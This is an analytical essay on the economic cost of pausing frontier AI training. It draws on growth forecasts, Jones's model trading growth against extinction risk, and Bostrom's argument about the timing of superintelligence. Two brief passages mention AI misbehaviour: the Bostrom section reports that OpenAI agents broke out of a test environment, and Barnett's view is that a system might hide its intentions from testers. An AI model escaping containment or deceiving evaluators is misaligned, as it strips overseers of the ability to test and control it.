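AI can raise GDP through demand, as companies build data centres and shareholders spend their gains, or through supply, as workers produce more with better tools. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates the effect on demand with the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy. He concludes that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending on them has risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. Shareholders' spending from the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%.

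Furman's figure means that after roughly two years of the boom, GDP is 0.6% higher than it would otherwise have been, not that it grows 0.6 points faster every year. Other estimates are much larger. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) covers a report that attributes about a third of US growth to AI-related developments. Any estimate that counts the spending without subtracting imports will be well above Furman's.

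There is less agreement about productivity. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that companies have entered a "harvest phase", in which they collect the gains from a new technology after spending time and money reorganising around it, which holds productivity down at first. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that AI's effect on productivity is still small and that the recent improvement probably has causes older than generative AI. If they are right, stopping frontier training today would sacrifice little present output apart from the investment boom.

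### Forecasts from small gains to explosive growth

Economists at Anthropic's research institute and several universities have modelled what AI might do to the American economy by 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario, and *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the GDP each implies. The growth rates in the table are calculated from those figures and a starting GDP of about $31 trillion in January 2026.

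| Scenario | US GDP in January 2030 | Compared with no AI | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.6 trillion | – | 2.0% |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8% higher | 4.1% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32% higher | 9.4% |

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed American adults, the median answers matched the substantial scenario.

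NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) reports that the scenarios differ in their assumptions about how capable and flexible AI becomes, how quickly people adopt it, whether it supports or replaces workers, and whether replaced workers find other jobs. Only AI's capability and flexibility depend directly on frontier training. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* lets readers enter their own assumptions about capability and use. Anthropic has an interest in high expectations for AI, but the range of assumptions readers can enter covers the views of most sceptics.

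People who work in AI tend to expect something near the extreme scenario or beyond it. Dario Amodei has spoken of growth of 10 to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% or more. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think rates above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They accept that AI's abilities are exploding. But they argue that double-digit growth would require five things at once:

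- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI has automated.
- Someone can afford the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

The condition about spending is the least obvious. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can produce and half on things it can't, such as land or a nurse's companionship. If output of the first kind grows by 20% a year and the second by 1%, the economy grows by about 10.5%. But people usually spend a smaller share of their income on things that become cheap, as they have with food. Once the share spent on AI's products falls to a fifth, the economy grows by less than 5% a year with the same progress in AI.

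Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about the size of the economy before its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, more than twice the usual pace. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. They have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

According to O'Neill and colleagues, growth forecasts differ so much largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. The lowest forecasts, of a few percent of GDP over a decade, cover only the effects of models such as GPT-4. The more growth better models would bring, the more a pause would forfeit. Someone who thinks slow adoption and scarce land will hold growth to 4% can't also object that a pause would forfeit growth of 10%.

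### If capability froze and existing models spread

Most pause proposals would leave existing models in use, so growth during a pause would probably exceed 2%. There seems to be no published forecast of how much growth would continue if models stopped improving. The low estimates O'Neill and colleagues describe are the nearest substitute, and they imply a few tenths of a percentage point of extra growth a year. But the models of late 2026 can do far more than GPT-4 could, so those estimates are better treated as a minimum.

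Existing models could still spread much further. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, compared AI with the electric motor. Earlier factories had used belts to drive their machines from a large central engine. Electric motors allowed a better layout, but only if manufacturers were willing to redesign the building. If companies have to reorganise as thoroughly for AI, the gains from today's models could take a decade or more to arrive, with or without a pause.

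The reader of Barnett's essay who expected growth above 5% after a freeze in 2027 thought most of it would come from robots. This reader argued that AI was already intelligent enough for much manual work, and that what remained was ordinary engineering, such as choosing which robots to mass-produce and training them for particular jobs. The reader predicted that robots would then do at least a tenth of manual labour by 2030, but Barnett rejected this forecast.

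Even if the reader is right about robots, growth would not necessarily exceed 5%. Suppose manual workers' wages make up a fifth of GDP. If robots that cost nothing took over a tenth of that work, they would free up labour worth 2% of GDP, adding about 0.7 points to growth each year for three years. For growth to exceed 5%, existing AI would have to add more than twice that much in offices and laboratories. The reader's growth forecast with frozen AI is also higher than what Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline for AI that keeps improving.

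Robot makers have a reason to delay choosing a design while AI is improving quickly, because the models of 2028 may learn new jobs faster. A pause would remove that reason. The same may be true for a hospital or bank that expects any system it buys to be obsolete within a year.

A plausible guess is therefore that growth would be between 2% and 4% if AI capabilities were frozen. The table shows what a five-year pause would cost under different assumptions.

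| Growth without a pause | Growth during the pause | Output lost by year five | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 9% | 2.5 years |
| 4% | 3% | 5% | 1.2 years |
| 10% | 2% | 31% | 4 years |
| 10% | 3% | 28% | 3.4 years |
| 15% | 2% | 45% | 4.3 years |
| 15% | 3% | 42% | 3.9 years |

The spread of existing models would offset half the loss if better AI would bring only moderate growth, but very little of it if the growth would be explosive. GDP is an incomplete measure of the loss. Moll and Imas note that it may miss some of AI's benefits, while O'Neill and colleagues would subtract the environmental damage that explosive growth could do.

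### Halting the investment boom

A pause could also reduce output in the short run by ending the rush to build data centres. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* puts the planned investment at $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year. That is a larger share of GDP than the country spent on its railway, highway or telecommunications booms.

In Furman's simulation, if the data centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which is far from a recession. The effect is small partly because foreign suppliers would bear much of the lost spending, and partly because the boom has been holding back other investment, such as house-building, by pushing up interest rates. If the boom ended, the Federal Reserve could lower rates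 again.

The loss of growth may be larger than the model shows. Furman, in *What If?*, cautions that the model tends to show small responses and handles the financial system poorly. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch, and their shares could fall sharply if the government ordered them to stop improving their product. If shares lost $10 trillion in value and households cut spending by three cents for every dollar they lost, spending would fall by $300 billion, about 1% of GDP. Losses at banks and other lenders would add to this.

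A pause on frontier training need not end the AI investment boom. Companies would still need more data centres to run existing models for more customers, though investors who had bet on AGI might finance fewer of them.

In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) answers a listener who worried that safety measures would mean losing America's bet on AI. He thinks people should get more comfortable with losing it, because the money invested equals only a year or two of GDP growth. That comparison is fair for the money companies have already spent, but it will be less reassuring if they carry out the whole $10.3 trillion plan, which equals about a third of a year's GDP. A pause will therefore probably become more disruptive the longer governments wait.

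### Jones's model of growth and extinction

None of these figures shows whether a pause is worth its cost. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who also worked on the Anthropic scenarios, has built a simple model of the trade-off. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by a proportion *g* for every year people use it, but carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone in that year. They should keep using it as long as

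*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. If AI adds 10% to consumption and the risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so continuing is worthwhile. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, so stopping at once is better.

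As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure as *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. At a 1% annual risk, people should then run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. Jones chose the annual risks for illustration, so the contrast between the two cases is more informative than the exact figures.

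In a fuller version, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and all the risk comes at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| Value of *γ* | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
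| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The figure for infinite consumption is only 7.1% because, when *γ* is 2, present consumption already gives people six sevenths of the greatest wellbeing that consumption can bring. Infinite wealth could add only the last seventh, and ordinary growth would bring half of that anyway, once Jones discounts the future. This leaves one fourteenth, or 7.1%.

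The acceptable risk is higher if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does. If AI would halve the death rate, people would be risking their lives to gain years of life, and the acceptable risk rises to more than one in four. Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk, above 10% within a decade, would justify stopping if AI offered only wealth and *γ* were 2 or more, but might not if AI also doubled lifespans. Giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero when AI brings only wealth, but can raise it above 90% when AI also extends lives, because future generations would live longer too.

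Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, because extinction would also prevent everything humanity might go on to do. On that view, the acceptable risk is lower than the table shows.

The table also compares using AI with never using it, which is closer to what Stop AI wants than to a pause. Applying Jones's formula to a five-year delay, with *γ* at 2 and growth at 2% during the delay, gives a much less demanding test. If AI would bring only wealth, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 2% to about 1.2%. If AI would also halve the death rate, even eliminating a 2% risk would not justify the delay, but cutting a 10% risk to below about 7.6% would.

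Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* extends the model to include pauses that make AI safer. In 2025 Houlden fixed a programming error that had made the code stop at a local optimum, and found that the best pause was in some cases longer than zero after all.

### Bostrom and the lives lost to delay

Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* first made PauseAI's founder worry about AI, now emphasises the people who would die during a pause. About 170,000 people die every day, or 310 million in five years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing. Bostrom compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

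He considers only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 more years to live on average. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. A gamble with a probability *x* of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

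Bostrom compares launching AGI now with never launching it. When he allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best choice is often to wait, usually for less than ten years. Waiting makes little sense when the risk is already low, or when safety research is so slow that people would die before it achieved much. It makes more sense for people who care less about the distant future, or who value their tenth century of life less than their first.

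Bostrom prefers a later pause than PauseAI does. He suspects that safety researchers will learn fastest once they can study an AGI, so he would often move quickly until one exists and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His plan assumes that a finished AGI would stay under control while people tested it. OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July, which is a reason to doubt that assumption, and campaigners who want to halt training would say that Bostrom's pause might begin too late.

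Bostrom's timing model also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide, over three times the real number. At the real rate of about 0.76%, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people now alive if it raised the chance of a good outcome from 90% to just over 90.7%. At Bostrom's rate, the chance would have to exceed 92.3%. Both calculations assume that rejuvenation would reach everyone as soon as a superintelligence was released. Clinical trials and high prices could delay it for years, so many of those who died during a pause might have died anyway.

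A pause would hurt the old, the sick and the poor most because they have the most to gain from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old would lose less by waiting. Jones similarly finds that people with little to spend should be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. But companies in rich countries would be taking that gamble for them, and the poor are not guaranteed the gains in either model.

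In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The label is partly unfair because Bostrom recommends pausing in many of his scenarios, though in some of them he would also speed up the work that leads to AGI.

A critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that society should not decide when to build superintelligence by considering existing people alone. A reply pointed out that governments usually consider even fewer people, since they pay little attention to foreigners. That describes governments fairly, but it doesn't justify considering only existing people. Another reader noted that ordinary people want things that a sum of life-years leaves out, such as the world's survival. Someone who wants that might reasonably accept a shorter life in exchange for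 a lower risk of extinction.

### A pause that never ends

All these losses grow if the pause lasts longer than its supporters intend. After 20 years, output in the opening example would be 149 with 2% growth and 673 with 10% growth. If a pause planned for five years had a one in four chance of lasting 20, the expected delay would rise from four years to about seven. At the present rate, more than 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year pause.

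Barnett warned in 2023 that laws might hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date, and he put the chance at 10 to 50%. Past moratoriums have varied in how long they lasted. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research, but the 1958 pause in above-ground nuclear tests led to a 1963 treaty that still stands. Countries have also kept their bans on human cloning. Barnett expected restrictions on AI to last if developers had to prove their systems safe, because a system might hide its intentions from testers. He doubted that anyone could meet such a standard within decades.

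Barnett also thought a long pause would need increasingly harsh enforcement. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if an international ban made chips ten times as expensive, better hardware could cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms would lower the cost of training further. Small groups could eventually train dangerous models, and he feared that only a worldwide police state could stop them.

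One critic replied that people and governments would give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. If so, cheaper training would limit how long a pause could last, and so how much growth was lost. But a collapse might end badly, because the first developer to break the pause would probably not be the most careful one. Bostrom adds that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so AI would make a sudden and dangerous jump once training resumed.

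Legislators could reduce the risk of a pause accidentally becoming permanent by writing a law that expired after five years unless they voted to renew it. But companies would then know when they might resume, and could stockpile chips for that date. The law would also have to limit how quickly they scaled up training afterwards, to prevent a sudden jump.
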